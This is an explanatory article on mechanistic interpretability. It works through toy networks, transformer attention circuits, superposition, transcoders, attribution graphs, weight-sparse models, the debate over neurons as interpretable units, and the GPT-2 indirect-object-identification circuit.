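# Decoding neural network weights into human-readable algorithms: the work it takes and why the result is hard to check

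## What it means to turn weights into an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine-learning research that studies the inside of trained neural networks. Its most ambitious aim is to turn the numbers that make up a network into a human-readable description of the algorithm they carry out. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the target as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to sketch a program.

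Weights need decoding because nobody writes the procedure a neural network follows. Engineers choose a structure and a training objective, and an automatic process adjusts the numbers until the network performs well, which leaves the engineers with a working system but no account of how it works. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that years after a large model is trained, its makers and users still come across abilities they did not know about, some of them harmful. A readable algorithm might explain such problems, or even predict them. So far researchers have extracted algorithms only from small networks and fragments of larger ones. The work takes a lot of labour, and they often cannot be sure that the algorithm they wrote down is the one the network runs.

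### A network small enough to read

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by passing them through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which the next layer takes as input. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. Researchers measure a network's size by its number of parameters, which are the weights plus any other constants that training sets.

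Here is a network with two inputs, x and y, three ReLU neurons and one output. It has nine weights:

| Neuron | Weight from x | Weight from y | Weight to the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Written out, the output is

$$\text{ReLU}(x-y) + \text{ReLU}(y) - \text{ReLU}(-y).$$

Together, B and C contribute y to the output. When y is positive, B equals y and C is zero. When y is negative, B is zero and C equals the absolute value of y, which the output weight of −1 makes negative again. A is the amount by which x exceeds y, or zero if x is smaller. Adding this to y gives the larger of the two numbers. For x = 3 and y = −2, the activations of A, B and C are 5, 0 and 2, and the output is 5 + 0 − 2 = 3.

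The reader supplies the word "larger" after recognising a familiar function in the sum. No single weight in the table corresponds to that word.

Training rarely produces numbers this tidy. *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, includes one with ten parameters and two ReLU neurons. It reads two numbers in turn and has to report the position of the smaller one. ARC first rescaled the neurons, which changes the network's weights but not its behaviour. ARC could then prove that the network's answer depends on the sign of $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where both coefficients are positive but take different values in different regions of the input space. In the two regions that contain the close decisions, the coefficients should be equal, but they agree only to about 1 part in 2,000, so the network gets about one case in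 13,000 wrong. ARC also wrote an ideal version by hand, with every weight set to exactly +1 or −1. That version never errs, because it implements exactly the algorithm that the trained network closely approximates, which is to subtract one number from the other and check the sign.

ARC analyzed this network more or less exhaustively, region by region, but that approach quickly becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Another network in the collection, with 432 parameters, has 16 neurons and processes a sequence of ten numbers. Each neuron can be either zero or active at each of the ten steps, which in principle allows up to $2^{160}$ combinations. ARC therefore looked for structure instead. It found that one neuron holds, approximately, the largest number so far excluding the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that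 maximum. ARC interpreted five neurons in this way, but most of the other eleven have much denser connections, and it did not fully explain the network. The largest network in the collection that ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood has 32 parameters.

### Inside a transformer

Language models are transformers, and a transformer has more kinds of parts than the networks above. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. As the text passes through the layers, each layer reads from this list, computes something and adds its result back in. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for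 Transformer-Based Language Models*, write one layer's work as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $h_i^l$ is the stream for token i after layer l, $a_i^l$ is what the attention heads add and $f_i^l$ is what the feed-forward neurons add. The feed-forward neurons resemble those in the small example and work on each token separately.

Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head has four weight matrices, but Elhage and colleagues showed that they act only as two products. The QK product, $W_Q^T W_K$, takes the streams of two tokens and gives a score for how strongly the head should read from one when working on the other. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The OV product, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from the tokens it reads and how that changes the stream at the destination. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head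 adds

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)$$

to token i. An analyst can thus study where a head reads from separately from what it copies.

Two heads can implement a small algorithm. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr D", and the model splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". A head in an early layer records, in the stream at "urs", that the previous token was "D". A head in a later layer, working at the second "D", has a QK product that gives a high score to any position that followed a "D". It therefore reads from "urs", and its OV product makes "urs" more likely as the next token. Together, the two heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that came after it. Researchers call the later head an induction head and the pair an induction circuit.

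The word "circuit" has shifted in meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used it for a set of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, together with the weights that connect them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also allows whole attention heads and feed-forward layers as nodes, with edges representing the flow of information. A circuit in this newer sense may show only how large components are connected, so someone still has to work out what each component computes.

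The problem of size in models with billions of weights already appears in very simple transformers. Elhage and colleagues took models with one layer of attention and no feed-forward neurons, and multiplied each head's QK and OV products out to the vocabulary. This gave two tables per head, in which every entry has a plain meaning, such as how much reading "keep" raises the chance of "mind". The large entries revealed some of what the models do, including mistakes. For example, a head that promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay", because it stores where to read and what to write separately. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of such a model to understanding what it means to query a large database. Nothing about the algorithm remains mysterious,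 but there is still far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" mentions GPT-3 for contrast, a large language model with 96 layers and feed-forward neurons. The paper leaves such neurons out of the models it studies, partly because researchers had had much less success in understanding them. One known obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so that one neuron takes part in several unrelated concepts.

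### The comparison with a compiled program

Turning weights into an algorithm resembles working out what a program does from its binary, the machine instructions a computer runs, when the source code is lost. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss et al., 2021) likens a network's weights to the assembly instructions in a large binary. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) extends the comparison, matching the architecture to the processor, the activations to memory, and a neuron (or a combination of neurons) to a variable.

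The comparison with a program gives a reason to think the task is possible. A program can accept far more inputs than anyone could try, yet a reverse engineer can understand it because the code, like a network's weights, is a finite description of what happens on all of them. The comparison also shows where much of the difficulty lies. A weight can't be understood without knowing what the activations at both ends stand for, just as the line "y = x + 5" can't be understood without knowing what x and y stand for. In the image network InceptionV1, for example, a 5-by-5 grid of weights connects an early neuron to a later one. The grid is unintelligible from its numbers alone, but Olah and colleagues had established that both neurons respond to curves at the same angle, so they could see that the strong positive weights trace out the curve.

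In other ways a network is harder to decode than a binary. A processor's manual defines each instruction, such as "compare" or "jump". A network's architecture uses only multiplication, addition and a few fixed functions throughout, so the analyst has to supply every higher-level operation and argue that it fits the weights.

Olah notes in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that training goes directly from an objective to the weights, with nothing like source code in between. An analyst of a trained network therefore has no original to compare a reconstruction with, whereas someone who decompiles a binary could in principle compare the result with the code a person wrote. Olah guesses that any interesting real network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but argues that a task can be nontrivial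 without being impossible.

Comparing a network to a human-written program is most misleading about length. Programs are fairly short because people have to be able to write them. Training pushes for low error, which a network can reach with a huge table of special cases as well as with a neat procedure. There is evidence of both so far. Elhage and colleagues found that their one-layer models amounted to tables, but they considered two-layer models much more like programs running an algorithm. Bakalova (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, reports rewriting small trained transformers as short programs in a language designed to mirror the transformer's operations. Those models had learned simple tasks well enough to handle inputs longer than any in training, which is where one would most expect a compact rule. For a model of ordinary language,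 a complete short program may not exist.

### The stages of the work, and three different claims

An analyst starts by choosing a behaviour that the network performs reliably and deciding what will count as a part. If the parts are whole attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, the version of GPT-2 that Rai and colleagues use as an example has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers. The analyst then finds out which parts contribute to the behaviour, a step called localisation. This is usually done by ablation, which means replacing a part's output with zero or an average and checking whether the behaviour gets worse. The analyst then works out what each contributing part does, combines the explanations into an algorithm, and tests it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding the circuit (the parts involved) and interpreting it as distinct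 phases. The distinction matters because success at finding a circuit does not carry over to interpreting it.

Rai and colleagues list three standard tests of a circuit: whether it reproduces the behaviour on its own (faithfulness), whether every part of it is necessary (minimality) and whether anything is missing (completeness). All three only test which parts are in the circuit, so the scores would be the same however the analyst described each part.

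So it helps to distinguish between the claims "these parts matter", "this part does X" and "the network runs this algorithm". The nine-weight network above can illustrate all three.

Ablating neuron A makes the output y, even when x is larger. This supports only the claim that A matters, and whether a neuron appears to matter depends on the inputs tested. An analyst who tried only positive values of y would always find C at zero, conclude that it does nothing and drop it from the circuit. For x = 3 and y = −2, the remaining two neurons would then give 5 instead of 3.

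The claim "A computes how far x exceeds y" needs evidence about when A is active, how strongly, and how the output uses it. Gathering that evidence can take a lot of work in a real network. Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence that certain InceptionV1 neurons detect curves. For one of these, they wrote the weights by hand from their own explanation and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. They still could not rule out that some other, rare pattern also activates the neurons.

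"The network takes y and adds the excess" is a claim about all the parts and how their results combine. Correct outputs cannot establish it, because taking the average of x and y and adding half the gap between them gives the same answer for every pair of numbers. Activations help only partly, since reading them does not immediately explain the computations that produced them, as the interpretability company Goodfire notes. In the network with nine weights, anyone can look at the table and see that nothing in it takes an average. ARC's researchers, working on a network with 432 weights, could say what some of the neurons held but not how the whole network reached its answer.

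## Choosing the parts to explain: neurons, attention heads or learned features

The neurons are the obvious parts to explain in a network with nine weights, but in a language model the analyst has to choose between the neurons and attention heads that the architecture provides, features that a second network learns from the activations, and pieces of the weights themselves. This choice largely determines how much work is needed. If the parts have no short description, the analyst can't get beyond localisation. If they come from a second network, the analyst also has to show that the second network works like the first.

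### Three concepts in two neurons

The main argument against using neurons is superposition. Suppose part of a network has to register whether a text is in French, about baseball or about law, and has only two neurons to do it with. It can give each concept its own pattern of activations across both neurons. (Unlike ReLU neurons, the neurons in many recent language models can have negative activations.)

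| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Baseball | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer can recover a concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's pattern, adding the results and applying a ReLU. Writing $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the activations, the readout for baseball is

$$\text{ReLU}(-0.5\,n_1 + 0.87\,n_2).$$

A text about baseball gives 0.25 + 0.75, which is 1 after rounding. A French text and a legal text each give −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. The readouts for French and law work the same way, so two neurons are enough for three concepts as long as only one is present.

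Errors appear when concepts occur together. A French text about baseball produces activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and the readouts for French and baseball both fall to 0.5. If all three concepts are present, the patterns cancel and both neurons are zero, as they would be for a text about none of them. These errors do little harm if the concepts rarely occur together.

Suppose an analyst tries to label neuron 1. Its activation is positive for French and takes the same negative value for baseball and law, which are unrelated. An activation of 0.5 might mean a weak sign of French, or French combined with either baseball or law. Ablating the neuron doesn't separate the concepts, because it erases French entirely but also lowers the readouts for baseball and law from 1 to 0.75. The particular mixture is also arbitrary. The three patterns are arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. Rotating all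 three by the same angle, and the next layer's weights with them, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged but put a different mixture in each neuron.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation for such neurons, and it was the leading one until 2026.

### Neurons and heads as the network provides them

Neurons and attention heads are already parts of the model, so an analyst who uses them needs no second network and describes the model's actual computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, calls neurons a natural choice but doesn't use them because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

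A small model has few enough attention heads that researchers can test them one at a time. The best-known circuit that researchers have worked out by hand consists of heads and names the indirect object of a sentence. But Ameisen and colleagues object that components this large play many unrelated roles across different texts. A label that fits a head on one task may be wrong on another. Several heads may also perform one function together, so studying any one of them alone can mislead.

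### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo superposition. It takes the activations at one place in the original network, converts them into a much longer list of features, and rebuilds the activations from that list. Its training penalises both rebuilding errors and active features, so that only a few features are active at once. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would convert the two activations into three features, one each for French, baseball and law.

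A transcoder uses the same idea to imitate a computation. It reads what goes into a feed-forward layer and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for the layer's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

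Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of the features that read from it, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the attempted reconstruction of the feed-forward output. JumpReLU sets any input below a threshold to zero.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7%. The team also replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer research model with a transcoder that had 10 million features. The most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts, which excluded those that were easy for the original model.

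Learned features are often much easier to label than neurons, but their number and breadth depend on the size of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found only features that covered some of the prompts, and larger transcoders produced narrower ones. An analyst who wants a single "say 'during'" component has to combine several of these features.

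The other problem is that a transcoder can match the network's activations without computing them the same way. Given an analogy about Zagreb and Copenhagen, transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained separately on each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This shorter account leaves out a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other from layer to layer, so it is wrong on that point if the original network contains the loop.

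### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a way to show how features combine on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses such graphs to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

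The analyst starts with the replacement model, in which the transcoder's features replace the feed-forward neurons. This model often gives different answers from the original, so the analyst adapts it to the prompt by running the original model, fixing the attention shares and some scaling factors at their values from that run, and adding an error term wherever the transcoder's reconstruction differs from the true output. The adapted model then gives exactly the original's output on this prompt. This agreement isn't evidence that the features reproduce the neurons' output accurately, because the error terms correct any differences.

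With so much fixed, the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product. The graph has an edge from feature s to feature t with the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of s and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection through all the direct routes between them. The edges into a feature add up to its input, before the threshold. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the error terms.

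Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lost about 20% of the explained behaviour. On one prompt that asks for an acronym, switching from a lenient setting to the default reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55. It also lowered their score for how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for, from 0.87 to 0.70. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

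The analyst then reads the features and groups them by hand. In another acronym prompt, three features were active on the word "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers merged the three. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. In the Dallas graph, the groups included "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". One path ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and another ran more directly.

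The findings so far describe the replacement model. To test them on Haiku itself, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original network. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and Haiku then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised the sentence.

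The interventions are much coarser than the graph, though. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, and they tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. When Ameisen and colleagues checked the adapted replacement model as a whole, a disturbance had similar effects in it and in the original model one layer later, but the effects diverged considerably over further layers. A graph may therefore have the main steps right but many of the edges wrong.

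### Hours per prompt, and what the graphs leave out

In its 2025 account of the method, Anthropic estimated that analysing a prompt of tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases came from these successes. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, a satisfying explanation of one prompt takes more than a working day. Even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Anthropic (2025) later released software that produces the graphs for open-weight models, so users don't have to set up the method themselves, but they still have to interpret the graphs. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved its main focus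 away from full decomposition.

Labelling features takes much of the time and is easy to get wrong. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found one route that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and plotted when each feature was active. The plots exposed several labelling mistakes. For example, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" based on samples of ordinary text, but it actually responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. No one can make a complete plot like this for a feature about refusing requests.

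Error terms limit the explanation however well the features are labeled. An error node sends edges to other nodes but receives none, so the explanation stops wherever it reaches one. In one representative graph, made with the 10-million-feature transcoder, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back through features to the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to explain why Haiku refuses a request for malware written with scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't find what had triggered the refusal.

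Holding the attention shares fixed also means that the graph shows what moved between tokens but not why. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads to "Sally" in the output, but not why the model attended to the earlier "Sally". That reason lies in the QK product of an induction head. The graph also omits features that matter because something switched them off, since by default it contains only active features.

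### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. It writes the network's weights as a sum of simple components, chosen so that only a few matter for any one input. In the nine-weight network, one component could hold the three weights of neuron A, and another the six weights of B and C, which together pass y to the output. When y exceeds x, neuron A outputs zero, so deleting its component does not change the network's output. The two components match the two steps of the algorithm, "take y" (B and C) and "add the excess" (A).

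Components are appealing because one component can include everything that serves a single function, even when it is spread across several neurons. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) raise the main doubt, which is whether a learned decomposition reflects the network's computation or merely the objective that produced it. With nine weights and a known algorithm, anyone can see that the split is good, but a trained language model can't be checked this way.

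### Training the network to be readable

Another approach is to train a network to be easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero at each training step. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in a thousand. With so few connections per neuron, training is less able to spread a concept across many neurons.

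The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything outside it fixed at its average activation. The parts of these circuits were much smaller than attention heads. A node was a single neuron or a single channel (one number in the residual stream or inside a head), and an edge was a single nonzero weight. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted Python equally well.

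The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type, which determines the closing mark. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect these two neurons and its two attention channels to the rest of the network.

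In a circuit for closing nested lists, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and another makes the model write two closing brackets instead of one if the average is above a threshold. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. Gao and colleagues found this predicted error in the complete network and in dense models of similar ability. The error is better evidence for the explanation than the pruning scores, because nobody had selected the circuit for making it. But this circuit is also less self-contained. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified description omits parts with another 1,217.

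The team took roughly a researcher-day to interpret each of the three circuits by hand, even though it had picked tasks that looked simple and had pruned the circuits automatically first. The larger drawback is that a sparser model of the same total size predicts text less well. Matching a dense model's capability takes 100 to 1,000 times more computation in training and in use. The team had not managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and it thinks they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

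The method therefore produces a readable network rather than explaining one that people already use. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with learned translations between the two models' activations at every layer. When they changed the quotation-mark channel in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the wrong mark. As with a transcoder, though, the two models may compute matching activations in different ways.

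Even a sparse model is only partly readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether single weights have a meaning across all text, not just on one chosen task. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied and checked on new text whether this repaired most of the damage. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still had no short rule that worked. A rule that passes also identifies only when a weight matters, not what it does there.

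### The return to neurons

Much of this work would be unnecessary if neurons had clear meanings, and in October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they do. Cammarata had worked with Olah on the image network InceptionV1 and helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now calls that interpretation a mistake, because no later neuron recovers the combination supposedly hidden there. InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed almost entirely unintelligible. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

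Cammarata thinks most neurons that look polysemantic developed in steps that make sense. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call its inputs unrelated. But an analyst can trace how the neuron came to combine them, unlike in superposition, where the mixture is arbitrary.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, the essay estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting poles instead of whole neurons matters because a neuron can have a separate job on each side. In the example with three concepts, neuron 2 has one pole for baseball and one for law, while the negative pole of neuron 1 still responds to a mixture. Cammarata warns that the percentages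 depend on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single thing. By contrast, a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream. They used the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote one of the Gospels. Because these contexts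 are unrelated, the neuron looks polysemantic to someone who studies only what activates it, but it adds the same word in both. The 1% figure is not comparable with Cammarata's percentages because it counts only concepts that a neuron adds at the same moment, not all the jobs it has across different texts.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) made the most detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of a Qwen model that sends each token through a few selected groups of neurons, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from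 the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. This is a much stricter test of the descriptions than asking whether they look sensible. The team still found some neurons that are genuinely polysemantic.

Studies disagree on whether learned features work better than neurons. When Ameisen and colleagues compared learned features with neurons above a threshold, the features did substantially better on every measure. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a set of parts as sparse autoencoder features do. The two studies used different models and tests, so they don't settle which parts are easier to work with. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually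 less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure can be true even if Cammarata is right about neurons, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing what they compute together. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the results hold for the laboratories' unpublished architectures.

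If the argument for neurons holds, using them would save work mostly at the start. Researchers would not have to train a dictionary of 30 million features, and the explanation would contain no error nodes. Agents could write the labels once, and analysts could reuse them on every prompt instead of regrouping features each time.

The number of parts would still be a problem, and the problem gets worse as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, 21.5% in the largest against 37.9% in the smallest, but the largest still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. The Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied keeps 320 expert neurons per layer on each token. Haiku's transcoder,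 a much rougher approximation, averaged 235 active features across all layers combined. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Each of those neurons may have a readable label, but an analyst who wants the algorithm still has to work out how they combine.

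## Finding and explaining the components of one circuit by hand

The best-known attempt to work out how the parts of a language model combine covers a single kind of sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 heads. By their account, these heads find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the other. Researchers call the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object.

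The study became the field's standard example. It is now so well known that GPT-5 can describe the circuit's main groups of heads when asked, as an answer printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows. Later researchers have revised parts of the account and found omissions.

### The prompts and the score

To get many sentences that require the same behaviour, the team first wrote 15 templates and filled them with random single-token names, places and objects. It used every template with the first two names in both orders, so a model that always picked the first name would fail half the time.

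It also needed contrast prompts, which used the same templates but with three different names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so neither Alice nor Bob is the right answer. An activation from such a prompt still carries information about the grammar, but none that helps to choose between Mary and John.

The score compares two logits. A logit is the number a model gives each possible next token before softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The team subtracted the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". At a difference of zero the two names are equally likely, and each additional unit multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.72. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56. A prompt with exactly that difference makes the right name

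$$e^{3.56} \approx 35$$

times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name on 99.3% of the prompts, although it gave that name an average probability of only 49%, since other words also take a share. The score ignores those other words, and anything that raises both names equally cancels out. An analysis built on it can therefore explain why the model prefers Mary to John, but not why it predicts a name at all.

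### Removing a head and tracing a path

To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average output over contrast prompts from the same template. Replacing the output with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network depend on the head's usual output. An average over the original prompts would still have carried the information that some name had occurred twice, because every one of those prompts repeats a name.

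Ablation and ordinary activation patching both have a drawback when the aim is to find out how heads are connected. Suppose an early head changes the output of a later head, which then changes the prediction. Patching the early head changes the prediction too, so it may look as though the early head wrote the answer itself. The team developed path patching to separate direct effects from indirect ones. It tests the connection from one head, the sender, to a receiver, which is either the final output or an input of a later head:

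1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the contrast prompt, and record every head's output in both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the contrast prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs and let the feed-forward layers compute as usual.
3. Record the value that the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the original prompt one last time with only the receiver set to that value, let everything after it respond, and measure the change in the logit difference.

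The team repeated this for each possible sender and averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Computers do this part quickly, but the result is one number per head, which doesn't show what the head does.

### From the output back to the names

The search started at the output, worked backwards, and found seven classes of heads. They are listed here in the form layer.head, with both numbers counted from zero. The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John.

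| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they read |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at the second "John" where the first one is |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Provide the same signal by another route |
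| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute mainly when the name movers are missing |

Patching the direct path to the output lowered the score sharply for three heads. The team hypothesized that these heads, called name movers, attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to. On average, they gave the right name 59% of their attention. Over 500 prompts, the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Neither result shows that the heads would copy other names, so the team also tested the weights. It took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, which determines what the head writes, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of 1,000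 samples, compared with under 20% for an average head.

**Negative name movers.** Patching two other heads raised the score, so they normally work against the right answer. They read from names as the name movers do but write the opposite. When the team reversed the sign of the heads' OV matrices, the heads passed the copying test 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head. The team guessed that such heads may keep the model from being too confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

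**S-inhibition heads.** The next question was why the name movers read from "Mary" and not "John". Where they read from depends on the query, the part of the attention calculation that comes from the last word of the prompt. Path patching into the queries identified four heads. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The four heads read mostly from the second "John".

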